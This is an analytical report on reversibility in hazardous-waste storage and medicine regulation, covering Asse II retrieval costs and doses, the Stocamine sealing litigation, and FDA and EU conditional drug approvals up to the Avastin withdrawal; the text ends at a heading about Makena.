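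Estimates of the future cost are hard to compare because they cover different things. Junge Welt's *Asse* (2011) reported a figure of €2 billion for the retrieval, excluding the cost of closing the mine and disposing of the waste. It attributed the figure to the environment ministry, but a ministry spokeswoman wouldn't confirm it. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Asse-Räumung verschoben* reported that the 2020 plan came with an estimate of more than €3 billion just to reach the start of retrieval. BGE now puts the preparation alone at about €4.7 billion, including the cost of keeping the mine open and the emergency precautions. The members of parliament who questioned the government cited an uncertainty of about 30% in that figure, or roughly €3.3 billion to €6.1 billion.

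The Bundestag made retrieval the legal aim in 2013 without knowing what it would cost. Thirteen years later, there is still no official cost estimate for the retrieval itself or for the whole project. The government says one will be possible only when BGE has planned the retrieval in detail and knows how it will close the mine.

### Should Germany still try?

The first argument against retrieval is that it exposes workers to radiation now in order to protect people who will live thousands of years from now. The government replies that machines will do the work inside the chambers, so workers there should receive no significant dose, and that BGE will design everything else to stay within the legal limits. But people will still have to maintain and repair contaminated machines in the airlocks. The government gave no estimate of the dose they would receive, only a commitment to obey the limits,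 which is weaker evidence than a forecast.

BGE's own calculations also give opponents of retrieval an argument. In April 2026 the company presented estimates of what would happen if the mine flooded with the waste inside. If BGE had completed every emergency measure, the highest dose to people nearby would be about 20 microsieverts a year, some 2,500 years from now. The legal limit for people living near the site during retrieval is 300 microsieverts a year. Actual doses should be lower, but opponents can fairly ask whether avoiding a dose of 20 microsieverts a year is worth many billions of euros.

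One answer is that the 20-microsievert figure isn't reliable yet. BGE's preliminary figure in 2025 was 8 microsieverts after about 6,600 years. The 2025 results also suggested that most of the dose would come from the intermediate-level chamber, which would have been a good reason to empty it first. In the 2026 results, nearly all the storage areas contribute about equally. A model whose main findings change this much in a year isn't enough to decide whether to leave the waste in place for good.

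The figure also assumes that BGE finishes its emergency measures. With the barriers and filling only about 60% complete, roughly as they are now, the calculated peak rises to 450 microsieverts a year and comes after about 800 years. Even this calculation assumes that BGE pumps in all the magnesium chloride solution, which it doesn't have in store. Its current supplier could deliver 800 to 1,300 cubic metres a day, so delivering the full 1.2 million cubic metres would take two and a half to four years. BGE plans to stockpile the solution in a rented cavern, at a cost of about €494 million for the purchase, transport and 30 years of storage, but it doesn't expect to fill the cavern for about nine years.

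The strongest objection is probably that the mine may flood before BGE retrieves much of the waste. The money spent on the new shaft would then be lost, and BGE would have kept tunnels open for years when it could have filled them. BGE replies that it must complete the precautions before retrieval begins anyway, so most of the concrete serves both purposes. The government adds that the pillars are shortening more and more slowly, which it takes as evidence that the mine is stable for now. It still considers retrieval the safest solution.

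Some critics have the opposite worry, that BGE has quietly given up on retrieval and means to flood the mine. Christian Meyer, Lower Saxony's environment minister, told the broadcaster NDR that he was outraged to see retrieval put off indefinitely while BGE prepared for flooding. In his ministry's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, he insists that nobody should call retrieval into question. The concrete and the reserved cavern are poor evidence for the suspicion, because a company that intended to retrieve the waste would need them too. Progress on the new shaft is a better test, because BGE needs it only for retrieval. The critics will have a much stronger case if nobody has cleared the site by the end of 2031.

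The two goals do conflict over the waste chambers themselves. BGE is planning to fill one at the 750-metre level as a precaution, to stabilise the mine, and says it could still retrieve the drums in principle. The chamber at 725 metres is a harder case. BGE expects filling it to greatly reduce the radioactive material escaping from the chamber directly below, which contributes most of the dose in the 450-microsievert calculation. But the 725-metre chamber is second in line for retrieval, with a licence application due in early 2029. BGE is still deciding which chambers it has to fill in advance. Filling this one early would make a flood less harmful, but retrieval machines would then have to dig the drums out of the fill.

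## Stocamine: how a reversible waste store became permanent

Stocamine is an underground store for toxic but non-radioactive industrial waste in a potash mine at Wittelsheim, in Alsace. Unlike at Asse II, where nobody had arranged a way to retrieve the waste, the operator had a legal duty to keep one. A judgment of the local administrative court describes how that duty ended (Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg, 2025). On 3 February 1997 the prefect of Haut-Rhin, the state's representative there, allowed the Stocamine company to store up to 320,000 tonnes about 550 metres underground for 30 years, on condition that the storage was reversible. In 2023 the prefect removed the time limit. The mine still holds about 42,000 tonnes of waste.

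### What the permit promised

Miners dug galleries for the waste in the rock salt beneath the old potash seams. The permit required reversible conditions during operation, according to *Etude technique et financière de la faisabilité de la poursuite d'un déstockage* (2021), a presentation by the engineering consultancies Antea Group and Tractebel Engie to the site's monitoring committee. The operator therefore had to be able to bring the waste back up while the store was running. Thirty years from the date of the order would have ended in February 2027.

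After that, the default was removal, as under the 1991 law. But France's environmental code lets the prefect extend the permit indefinitely once the store has operated for at least 25 years, or once deliveries have stopped for at least one year. A store that fails early can therefore become permanent sooner than one that works. To get the extension, the operator has to submit an impact study and describe the alternatives.

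Deliveries to Stocamine ended after a fire broke out on 10 September 2002 in block 15, one of the storage areas. By then the company had put about 44,000 tonnes of waste underground, or 14% of what the permit allowed. Block 15 has been inaccessible since, with some 1,600 tonnes inside.

### The retrieval that worked

For more than a decade after the fire, the waste stayed where it was. L'essentiel's *Déchets dangereux interdits dans les mines d'Alsace* (2021) describes a long series of studies on the dangers of removing the waste and the risk to groundwater of leaving it there. During François Hollande's presidency, the state decided to remove most of the mercury waste and seal in the rest.

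Between 2014 and 2017, workers brought up about 2,400 tonnes of mercury and pesticide waste. This was about 5% of the stored tonnage, but Antea Group and Tractebel estimate that it held 95% of the mercury, while L'essentiel gives 93% of the mercury waste. The work also produced about 500 tonnes of new waste, which is still in the mine.

The work at Stocamine is better evidence about retrieval than the tests for nuclear repositories, in which engineers handled one package in a mock-up. At Stocamine, workers removed waste without a major incident, even though the roofs of the storage blocks had sagged and the bags were torn and squashed. The operation was small, and they finished it within about 20 years of the permit.

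Nearly half of what remains is residue from waste incinerators. The rest includes about 6,900 tonnes of arsenic waste, 5,200 tonnes of polluted soil and 3,300 tonnes of asbestos waste. Most of the packages are big bags, large fabric sacks that tear much more easily than steel drums.

### Why waiting made retrieval harder

As at Asse, the salt is creeping, so the mine is slowly closing. Earlier measurements showed the galleries closing by an average of 30 millimetres a year, with a range of 20 to 40. At the average rate, a gallery would lose about 90 centimetres over the 30 years of the permit. Nobody had measured the closure in the storage blocks, and the consultants couldn't inspect them, so they used a model to estimate it.

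As a gallery closes, the rock presses on the bags, and workers have to free each one and then shore up the roof before they can reach the next. The consultants estimated that removing a row of about ten packages would take 2 hours 25 minutes in a gallery that miners had already stabilised, but more than 13 hours in a badly deformed one. Each year of delay therefore makes the waste slower to remove and means workers spend longer under a weaker roof.

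The equipment was also wearing out. A new retrieval would have required replacing 90% of the mining vehicles and the whole drainage network. In April 2023 the engineering company Redpath Deilmann reported that the cast-iron lining of the Joseph shaft, which leads to the waste, was heavily corroded. The shaft would soon need a steel lining if cracks appeared, and the operator would have to fill it within five years in any case. Repairs would be difficult because miners need two ways out, so nobody could go down to maintain the galleries while one shaft was closed, and it might not be safe for the miners to return afterwards.

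The permit required the operator to do the work needed to keep the storage reversible. The Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg found no sign that Stocamine had done this work regularly or satisfactorily. Opponents of permanent storage said the mine had not been properly maintained between 1999 and 2014, or after 2017. The operator, by then called Mines de Potasse d'Alsace (MDPA), blamed the natural movement of the salt. Both explanations can be true, because salt always creeps and mine operators manage the creep through maintenance.

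The court called the failure regrettable but declined to decide who was to blame. It had to judge the new permit by the mine's condition at the time, and retrieval by then looked too dangerous. The damage therefore helped the operator's application for a permanent permit, and the court didn't hold the operator's neglect against it.

### Three studies in five years

In a 2018 study for the government, the French geological survey, BRGM, concluded that workers could still remove all the waste outside block 15 and then finish sealing the mine around mid-2030, as long as the work started soon.

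The government didn't start the work. In February 2019 the environment minister announced another study, this time of a partial retrieval that could run until 2027. MDPA hired Antea Group and Tractebel that September to do the study. The two firms compared five kinds of retrieval with sealing the mine immediately, and assumed that whichever option the government chose would begin in January 2021.

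| Option | Tonnes removed | Years of retrieval | Sealing finished | Cost (€ million) | Risk of accidents underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal at once | 0 | none | 2025 | 128 | not compared |
| Remove everything outside block 15 | 40,370 | 8.4 | April 2034 | 456 | high |
| The same, but leave incinerator residue, asbestos and waste from the first retrieval | 16,776 | 7.3 | December 2031 | 374 | medium |
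| Remove the waste most likely to affect groundwater | 9,534 | 6.4 | June 2031 | 333 | medium |
| Remove what is possible, then seal by the end of 2027 | 5,402 | 3.2 | November 2027 | 205 | low |
| Seal part of the mine, remove what is possible, then finish sealing by the end of 2027 | 10,634 | 4.1 | December 2027 | 239 | low |

The consultants rated the everyday risks to workers, such as asbestos and falling rock, as high for every kind of retrieval.

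Disposing of the waste elsewhere would account for only about €19 million of the €456 million. Removing it and securing the galleries would cost €172 million, and keeping the mine running for more than 13 years would cost another €156 million. This is why removing a quarter of the tonnage would still cost almost three quarters as much as removing everything. Retrieval would also make the final sealing more expensive, because emptied blocks need more filling. The consultants estimated that sealing would take 214,000 cubic metres of grout after a full retrieval and 105,000 without one.

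Politicians still use these figures. In October 2025, Fernandes, Regol and colleagues asked the National Assembly for the full €456,050,100 (*Amendement n° II-CD88*), but withdrew the amendment before it was discussed. In November, Meurin, Fernandes and colleagues proposed a first payment of €44.6 million, taken from money already meant for the mine (*Amendement n° II-2003*, 2025).

The €456 million estimate is too low for a retrieval starting now, because it uses 2020 prices and leaves out closing the shafts. Meurin and colleagues say the whole works would take 8.4 years, but in the consultants' timetable that covers only the retrieval, and sealing continues for almost five years afterwards. On that timetable, work that began in January 2026 would end in April 2039, even if the galleries had not deteriorated since 2020. Sealing alone would have cost €128 million, however, so retrieval would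 have added €328 million.

In January 2021 the environment minister, Barbara Pompili, chose to seal the mine. Contractors would fill the blocks with grout and build 12 concrete barriers around them. In February 2023 BRGM inspected the site again and concluded that its 2018 plans, which had depended on a quick start, no longer fitted the speed at which the galleries were closing. In the five years between BRGM's two reports, the state neither removed more waste nor finished sealing the mine.

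### The permanent permit in court

MDPA applied for an unlimited permit in January 2015, and the prefect granted it in March 2017. In October 2021, a few weeks before contractors were due to pour the first concrete, an appeal court in Nancy annulled the permit. Franceinfo's *StocaMine* reports that the court found MDPA hadn't shown it could afford to look after the site indefinitely. According to Notre Affaire à Tous' *CE, ord., 16 février 2024, n° 489591, “Stocamine”*, a case note from an environmental law association, a second order was also annulled in January 2023. The prefect issued a third on 28 September 2023.

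The environmental association Alsace Nature and several residents asked the Strasbourg court to suspend the new order. On 7 November 2023 the judges suspended it and told the prefect to have the mine maintained in the meantime. They relied on the right of future generations to a healthy environment, which the Constitutional Council had recognised days earlier in a case about Cigéo. Notre Affaire à Tous describes them as the first administrative judges to apply it.

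The suspension lasted just over three months. On 16 February 2024 the Conseil d'État overturned it without ruling on the rights of future generations. The court found that it was urgent to begin sealing. In its view, workers had already removed the waste most dangerous to groundwater, full retrieval was no longer conceivable, and the mine would be safe to enter only until the end of 2027.

In its full judgment of 17 June 2025, the Strasbourg court rejected all three challenges to the permit. It accepted that the project rules out reversibility by design. But it found no evidence that anyone could still retrieve the waste before the galleries closed, so it considered sealing the best way to protect the water, and therefore the people who would later need it. On this reasoning, the right to leave future generations a choice protects them only while the waste can still be retrieved.

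The regional authority, the Collectivité européenne d'Alsace, asked that if the waste could not be retrieved now, the operator keep the storage reversible for at least another 100 years, the minimum French law sets for Cigéo. The court refused because any route left open to the waste would substantially weaken the barriers and the plugs in the shafts. Nuclear engineers describe the same conflict between access and passive safety, but it was harder to resolve at Stocamine because the galleries were already failing.

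The opponents also argued that the authorities had consulted the public too late under the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement that requires public participation while all the options are still open. The court replied that the consultation file had described the alternatives. Even if the file had made sealing look like the only choice, the court said, it hadn't swayed the public, since 98% of participants opposed sealing. That reply answers the legal complaint that people were misled, but it doesn't help people who wanted a say while retrieval was still practical.

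### Is the groundwater at risk?

Both sides accept that polluted brine could eventually reach the Alsace aquifer, which according to Fernandes and colleagues supplies more than five million people. Water will enter through 15 old shafts and fill the mine. Ineris, the national institute for industrial risks, estimated that the mine would take about 300 years to fill. A later estimate, based on new measurements, was 644 years. The concrete barriers should keep the water from filling the store itself for more than 1,000 years. The salt, which slowly shifts under pressure, will then squeeze brine back out.

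Under Ineris's assumptions, about 0.7 cubic metres of contaminated brine would escape each year and mix with 170 cubic metres of clean brine before reaching the aquifer. Only mercury would exceed drinking-water limits, and only close to the shafts. In the worst case, the area over the limit would be about 105 metres long and 50 metres wide.

The best argument for sealing is that the consultants found no demonstrated benefit to the local groundwater from any of the five retrieval options, compared with sealing at once. If they are right, further retrieval would expose workers to real danger for very little gain, whatever the deadline.

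The opponents replied that drinking-water limits are too narrow a test because they overlook aquatic life and hormone-disrupting chemicals, and that nobody knows exactly what is in the bags. On the first point, the court said that no law requires a stricter test, and that Ineris had used pessimistic assumptions and expected no harm to animals living in the groundwater. The court largely conceded the second point, finding that doubts remain about how quickly the mine will flood and whether Stocamine followed its rules for accepting waste, and therefore about how toxic the brine will be. This is a serious weakness because the predictions depend on the list of stored waste, although heavy dilution leaves some room for error.

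### Is 2027 a real deadline?

The opponents said the authorities had misled the public by presenting 2027 as the last possible date for retrieval. They have a point about where the date came from, since the minister had already named it in February 2019, before the consultants began work. Three of the consultants' five retrieval options ran well past 2027, and a gallery that closes by 30 millimetres a year narrows gradually rather than becoming impassable on a particular day.

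The court agreed that neither the 2018 nor the 2020 study had explicitly set 2027 as a cut-off. But it noted that the consultants' report treats the closing of the galleries as critical from that year, and it gave weight to BRGM's 2023 inspection. It also rejected the argument that the first retrieval proved a second would be safe. The consultants' plan for removing the waste most likely to affect groundwater would work only if no rock accident or other surprise occurred.

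The opponents also proposed sending in robots, as BGE intends to do at Asse. The court found that their proposal lacked detail and that current machines could explore or monitor the mine but not carry out a complex retrieval.

They had another reason to distrust the official account. The state owns all of MDPA, and the prefect who granted the permit also represents the state. The court held that this alone didn't prove bias. It also saw no need for a new independent review, because outside experts had examined the technical file in 2016. By the time the prefect issued the 2023 order, that review was seven years old and the condition of the galleries had kept changing.

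The corroded shaft is a stronger reason to doubt that retrieval is still possible, because it doesn't depend on the 2027 date. Redpath Deilmann's five years run out in the spring of 2028. Even the shortest of the 2020 retrieval options would have taken almost seven years from the start of work to the completion of the last barrier, so if it had begun in January 2026, workers would still have needed the mine in late 2032.

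## Conditional drug approval: the rules and the record

At Stocamine, the creeping salt gradually blocked access to the waste. A drug regulator, by contrast, can order a medicine off the market however long it has been sold. Finding out whether the medicine works, and then acting on the answer, is harder. Patients take it in the meantime, and a withdrawal can't restore the months they might have spent on a better treatment.

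Developers normally widen exposure to a new drug in steps. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo. Researchers can stop after any phase, when only trial participants have taken the drug. Approval widens exposure much further, because any doctor can then prescribe the drug.

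Under the US accelerated approval route, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a serious condition on early evidence and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 approved uses from 2009 to 2018. The trials supporting each approval had a median of 164 patients, and the confirmatory trials had a median of 520.

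### From surrogate endpoint to full approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, and Congress wrote it into statute in 2012, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022). To qualify, a drug usually has to improve a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA must consider the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

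Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain why this standard is weaker than it may sound. Some surrogates have a long record of predicting what treatment does for patients, including lower LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts for ordinary approval. Accelerated approval can rest on surrogates without that record. Even if patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, a drug that shrinks tumours may not lengthen life. A surrogate also doesn't measure harm, so a toxic drug can shrink tumours and still leave patients no better off.

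The early evidence on cancer drugs is often thin. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers the main trials behind 133 approvals that the FDA later either confirmed or ended. In 84% of them, the main measure was the response rate, roughly the share of patients whose cancer shrank. In 68%, every patient received the new drug, so there was no comparison group to show how long similar patients would have lived without it.

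When the FDA grants accelerated approval, it agrees with the company on dates for the confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug and can start formal proceedings if the company refuses. Many drugs have several approved uses, so a withdrawal may end one use while the drug stays on sale for the others. Sales continue by default, even after a missed deadline, until somebody acts to stop them.

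### Why sales can slow the trial

A patient who joins a randomised trial may be given the older treatment. Many patients accept that chance before approval, when the trial may be the only way to get the new drug. After approval, they can ask a doctor to prescribe it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment typically falls once a drug is on sale. Researchers may then have to test it in people with less advanced disease, in whom a large gain in survival is harder to show.

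The company also has less reason to hurry, since it already earns money from the drug and a negative result could end those sales. But some small companies can't pay for a confirmatory trial without that money. Making them finish the trial before selling the drug could mean nobody runs it.

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval avoids some of this delay. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the trial was under way at approval and 5.59 years when it wasn't. The companion study of withdrawals found a similar gap, with withdrawal taking 3.81 years when the trial was under way and 7.31 years when it wasn't.

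Neither study proves that the early start caused the difference. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, and the more beneficial drugs did convert faster. That explanation fits the withdrawals less well, because trials never confirmed those drugs' benefit. However, the second comparison includes only about a dozen withdrawn uses that had no trial under way at approval.

### The 2022 reform

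In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which changed the route in several ways:

- The FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, or within a set time afterwards.
- It must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- Companies must report on progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA must publish the reports.
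- The FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Al-Faruque (2024), in *Accelerated approval*, lists the grounds in the FDA's draft guidance for withdrawing a drug's approval faster. The agency may act if the company doesn't study the drug as required, if the trial fails to show a benefit, if other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company promotes it with false or misleading claims. The company still gets notice and a chance to appeal, and the public can comment. The one contested withdrawal under the new procedure took 7 months, compared with 11 and 30 months for the previous two.

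According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA has also said that a trial is "under way" only if enrolment has started, there is evidence of progress, and the completion date is realistic. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the rule by registering a trial without recruiting anyone.

The grounds for withdrawal resemble triggers, but they allow the FDA to act without requiring it to. Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest considering a stricter rule, under which the FDA would have to start withdrawal once it found that a company had missed its timeline without an acceptable reason. The agency would still judge whether the reason was acceptable, but it could not reject the reason and then do nothing. The FDA needs staff to apply any of these rules, and recent layoffs have raised doubts about whether it can meet its existing obligations.

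### How many approvals end, and how quickly

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Amgen, used FDA records to follow all 278 accelerated approvals from December 1992 to December 2021. The FDA had converted half of them (139) to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 (12%) had been withdrawn, and 107 were still pending.

The 3.2-year median covers only approvals that had already converted to full approval. A drug still waiting for its trial results after ten years is left out, so the median understates how long a newly approved drug is likely to wait.

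The same study counts approvals as on time if they are meeting deadlines the FDA agreed to extend, which makes delays look less common. It sets aside the 77 approvals awaiting confirmation that were less than 3.2 years old and classes 22 of the other 30 as on time. Twelve of those 22 had new deadlines, so only ten of the 30 were keeping to the original schedule. In a 2022 review cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the health department's inspector general used the original dates and found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were late. Some extensions had good reasons, such as the pandemic or cancers that progressed more slowly than expected, but patients still took an unconfirmed drug for longer than planned.

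Withdrawals have become much more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since. The increase began before FDORA gave the FDA new powers. In April 2021 the agency asked its cancer advisers to discuss six approvals whose trials had failed to confirm a benefit. After the meeting, companies voluntarily withdrew four approvals of this kind before the end of the year. The FDA also had more approvals to review, because it had granted 167 across all diseases from 2012 to 2021, compared with 59 in the previous decade.

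Withdrawals also seem to come sooner than they used to. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in public FDA data on cancer approvals, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* reports a similar fall in another study, from 9.9 years to 3.6.

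Part of the fall in average time to withdrawal may occur because researchers group approvals by the year the FDA granted them, and recent approvals haven't existed long enough to produce a slow withdrawal. A drug approved in 2016 and withdrawn in 2028, for example, would raise the average for its group. Findings on conversion also conflict. The time it took fell from 4.3 years to 2.3 according to Jenei and colleagues, but rose from 1.6 years to 3.6 in the study that Becker's describes. The FDA probably does act faster on failed drugs than it used to, but by less than the headline figures indicate.

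### What patients took in the meantime

RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes research on five cancer uses for which drugs lost approval after negative trials. Ravi Parikh and colleagues studied the health records of 4,342 patients who started treatment between 2016 and 2022. The drugs stayed approved for these uses for a median of 46 months and made up 26.1% of treatment starts in that time, ranging from 22.5% in bladder cancer to 41.4% in gastric cancer.

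The researchers chose these uses because the drugs had failed, so the 26.1% doesn't describe accelerated approvals in general, but it does show how widely a drug can be used before its approval ends. Doctors also cut back before the regulator acted. Across the five uses, the drugs' share of treatment starts was 35.5% before the negative trial was published and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

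*Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes a second study with similar results, in which Catherine Hwang and colleagues followed cancer drug prescriptions in a large group of commercially insured patients. Use generally fell after negative trial results, which preceded formal withdrawal by one to 47 months. Publishing a failed trial therefore achieves some of what withdrawal would, but in gastric cancer the drug still accounted for 38.6% of treatment starts after publication.

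### Are the life-years worth it?

The best-known estimate of the benefits, from *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, is that early access to cancer drugs gained American patients about 263,000 years of life between 2006 and 2022. According to the paper, Johnson & Johnson's drug division funded the research and carried it out with the consultancy Evidera. Johnson & Johnson sells cancer drugs, so it has a financial interest in the result.

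The researchers modelled 69 treatments that had survival data. They estimated how many patients took each one between accelerated and full approval and, from later trial results, how much longer those patients lived. According to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time*, they included drugs that companies later withdrew, which makes it less likely that they picked only the successful ones. AJMC's *The accelerated approval program for oncology drugs* reports a range of 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under different assumptions. The estimate of 263,000 life-years averages about three and a half months for each of the roughly 911,000 patients.

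*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) is an academic study of Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. It estimates that about 179,000 Medicare patients used drugs under 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 and gained 76,164 life-years, or roughly five months each. The study covers fewer people and fewer years than the industry-funded one, so the totals aren't comparable. But its average is higher, so industry funding doesn't seem to have produced a wildly inflated figure.

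The academic study is much more informative about who benefited. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Only 45% of patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that later ended in withdrawal. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each life-year. (The resemblance to the 263,000 life-years is a coincidence.)

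Both estimates treat the whole period between early and full approval as time gained, but the real gain depends on what would have happened without accelerated approval. A company that could not sell the drug until full approval might have finished the confirmatory trial sooner, which would make the gain smaller. If some companies would never have paid for the trial without early sales, the gain would be larger. Neither study shows which effect is bigger.

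Even if the higher estimate is right, it is a reason to approve promising drugs early, not to withdraw failed ones slowly. The gains came from drugs that worked, and the patients who benefited would have lost nothing if the other drugs had been withdrawn faster. The difficult cases are drugs with ambiguous trials, where a quick withdrawal might remove a useful drug.

### Does Europe's yearly renewal make withdrawal more likely?

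The European Union has a similar route called conditional marketing authorisation. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* lists its four criteria. The drug's expected benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to provide full data later, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the value of having it now must outweigh the risk of incomplete evidence.

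Unlike an American approval, the authorisation expires unless it is renewed. It lasts one year, and regulators renew it annually until the data confirm the effect, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains. In principle, this should make a failed or neglected drug much easier to remove.

*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed all 26 cancer drugs that received conditional authorisation in those years. By March 2025 only two had left the market, one after regulators recommended against renewal and the other at the company's request.

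| Study | Approvals | Followed until | Converted | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 US approvals, all diseases, 1992–2021 | December 2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Tibau and colleagues, on withdrawals | 167 US cancer uses, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 European cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | March 2025 | 38.5% | 7.7% | 53.8% |

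The American approvals had more time to fail, so the table's comparison is unfair to Europe. A closer comparison is the 22% withdrawal rate that Naci and colleagues cite for US cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023. Europe's two withdrawals out of 26 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 25%. These figures show no sign that yearly renewal makes withdrawal more likely, but the sample is too small to conclude that it makes withdrawal less likely.

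The individual records suggest why the default may have little effect. Of the 14 drugs that were still conditional in March 2025, four had passed the last date for the studies regulators had ordered. One of those dates was in March 2022, so that drug's authorisation had continued for three years after the missed deadline. The delay doesn't show that the drug was bad, because companies can submit good data late. But regulators who would hesitate to withdraw a drug can be just as hesitant to refuse a renewal, and the annual review then becomes a routine extension.

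Japan has a stricter default for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells. Conditional approval ends automatically if the company doesn't obtain standard approval within a fixed period. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* argues that this should make companies finish their studies, but it compares laws and has no results to test the prediction. Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed opposed an automatic end date in the United States because it would take away the FDA's discretion. Losing that discretion would be a drawback when a trial is late for a good reason, but it is also how the rule would put pressure on companies.

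### What a low withdrawal rate means

Two regulators can have the same withdrawal rate even if one protects patients much better. Suppose that each approves 100 drugs early. The first chooses well, so only six of the drugs turn out not to work, and it withdraws all six. The second chooses badly, so 30 don't work, but it also withdraws only six, leaving 24 ineffective drugs on the market. Both have a withdrawal rate of 6%.

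To tell good selection from weak enforcement, we need to know how many drugs failed. Beakes-Read and colleagues have evidence for good selection. They found that only five approvals were still in force at the end of 2021 after a trial that hadn't confirmed a benefit. If weak enforcement were common, that number should have been higher.

But the count depends on what the FDA accepts as confirmation. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* examined 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 after more than five years. For 19 (41%), the confirmatory trials showed no improvement in survival or quality of life, and another seven had no results yet. Of the 48 conversions in the study, 60% relied on surrogate measures. A drug can therefore move from accelerated to full approval, and count as a success in the conversion rate, without anyone showing that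 patients live longer or feel better.

A drug may help patients even if its trial shows no survival gain. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which is humane but makes the two groups' survival look more alike. Some trials are also too small to detect a modest gain. These problems could explain why a good number of the 19 showed no survival gain, but improvement on a surrogate still doesn't prove that a drug benefits patients.

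A rising withdrawal rate is also ambiguous, because it can result from stricter enforcement or from approving weaker drugs. Regulators could resolve much of this ambiguity by publishing, for every failed confirmatory trial, whether the approval ended and how many months that took.

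## Drug withdrawals: fast, slow and refused

Those dates are already public for three drugs, because the companies fought to keep the drugs on the market and the FDA had to document each step. The drugs are Avastin for breast cancer, Makena for preterm birth and Pepaxto for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. According to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024), these were the only accelerated approvals the agency had withdrawn itself by February 2024. Companies gave up the others themselves, sometimes at the FDA's request. In each contested case, the agency's drug evaluation centre proposed the withdrawal, and the commissioner or a stand-in decided.

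### Avastin: a benefit that shrank

Genentech was already selling Avastin for bowel and lung cancer when the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in February 2008. In the first trial, women who took it with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel went a median of 5.5 months longer before their cancer progressed, but they didn't live significantly longer. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency approved the drug anyway, on condition that two trials already under way showed a similar delay in progression or longer survival.

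In *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, Pazdur (2010) reports that Avastin delayed progression by 0.9, 1.2 or 2.9 months, depending on the chemotherapy, and that neither trial showed longer survival. Between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died from effects of the drug. Pazdur suspected that the first trial had overstated the benefit because researchers stopped it early, after 357 of the 546 planned events. An estimate made that early is less stable and may be too high by chance.

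The condition worked fairly well as a trigger, although it didn't define "similar". Avastin slowed the cancer in both trials, by more than chance would explain, so the argument was over how long the delay had to be to justify the drug's risks. Patients and their families sent the FDA many testimonials. Pazdur replied that women took Avastin with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell from one woman's recovery which drug had helped her. Some women might benefit, but no one knew how to identify them in advance.

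Genentech asked for a hearing, which took place in June 2011. The advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, as R&D World reports. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011, 11 months after the proposal and two years after the FDA received the trial results. Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, notes that nobody had completed the hearing procedure before.

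Hamburg's decision reversed the FDA's approval of Avastin for breast cancer but left its other approved uses in place, so the drug stayed on the market. Doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and a network of cancer centres continued to support that use, according to *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011).

### Makena: no benefit, and 30 months to act on it

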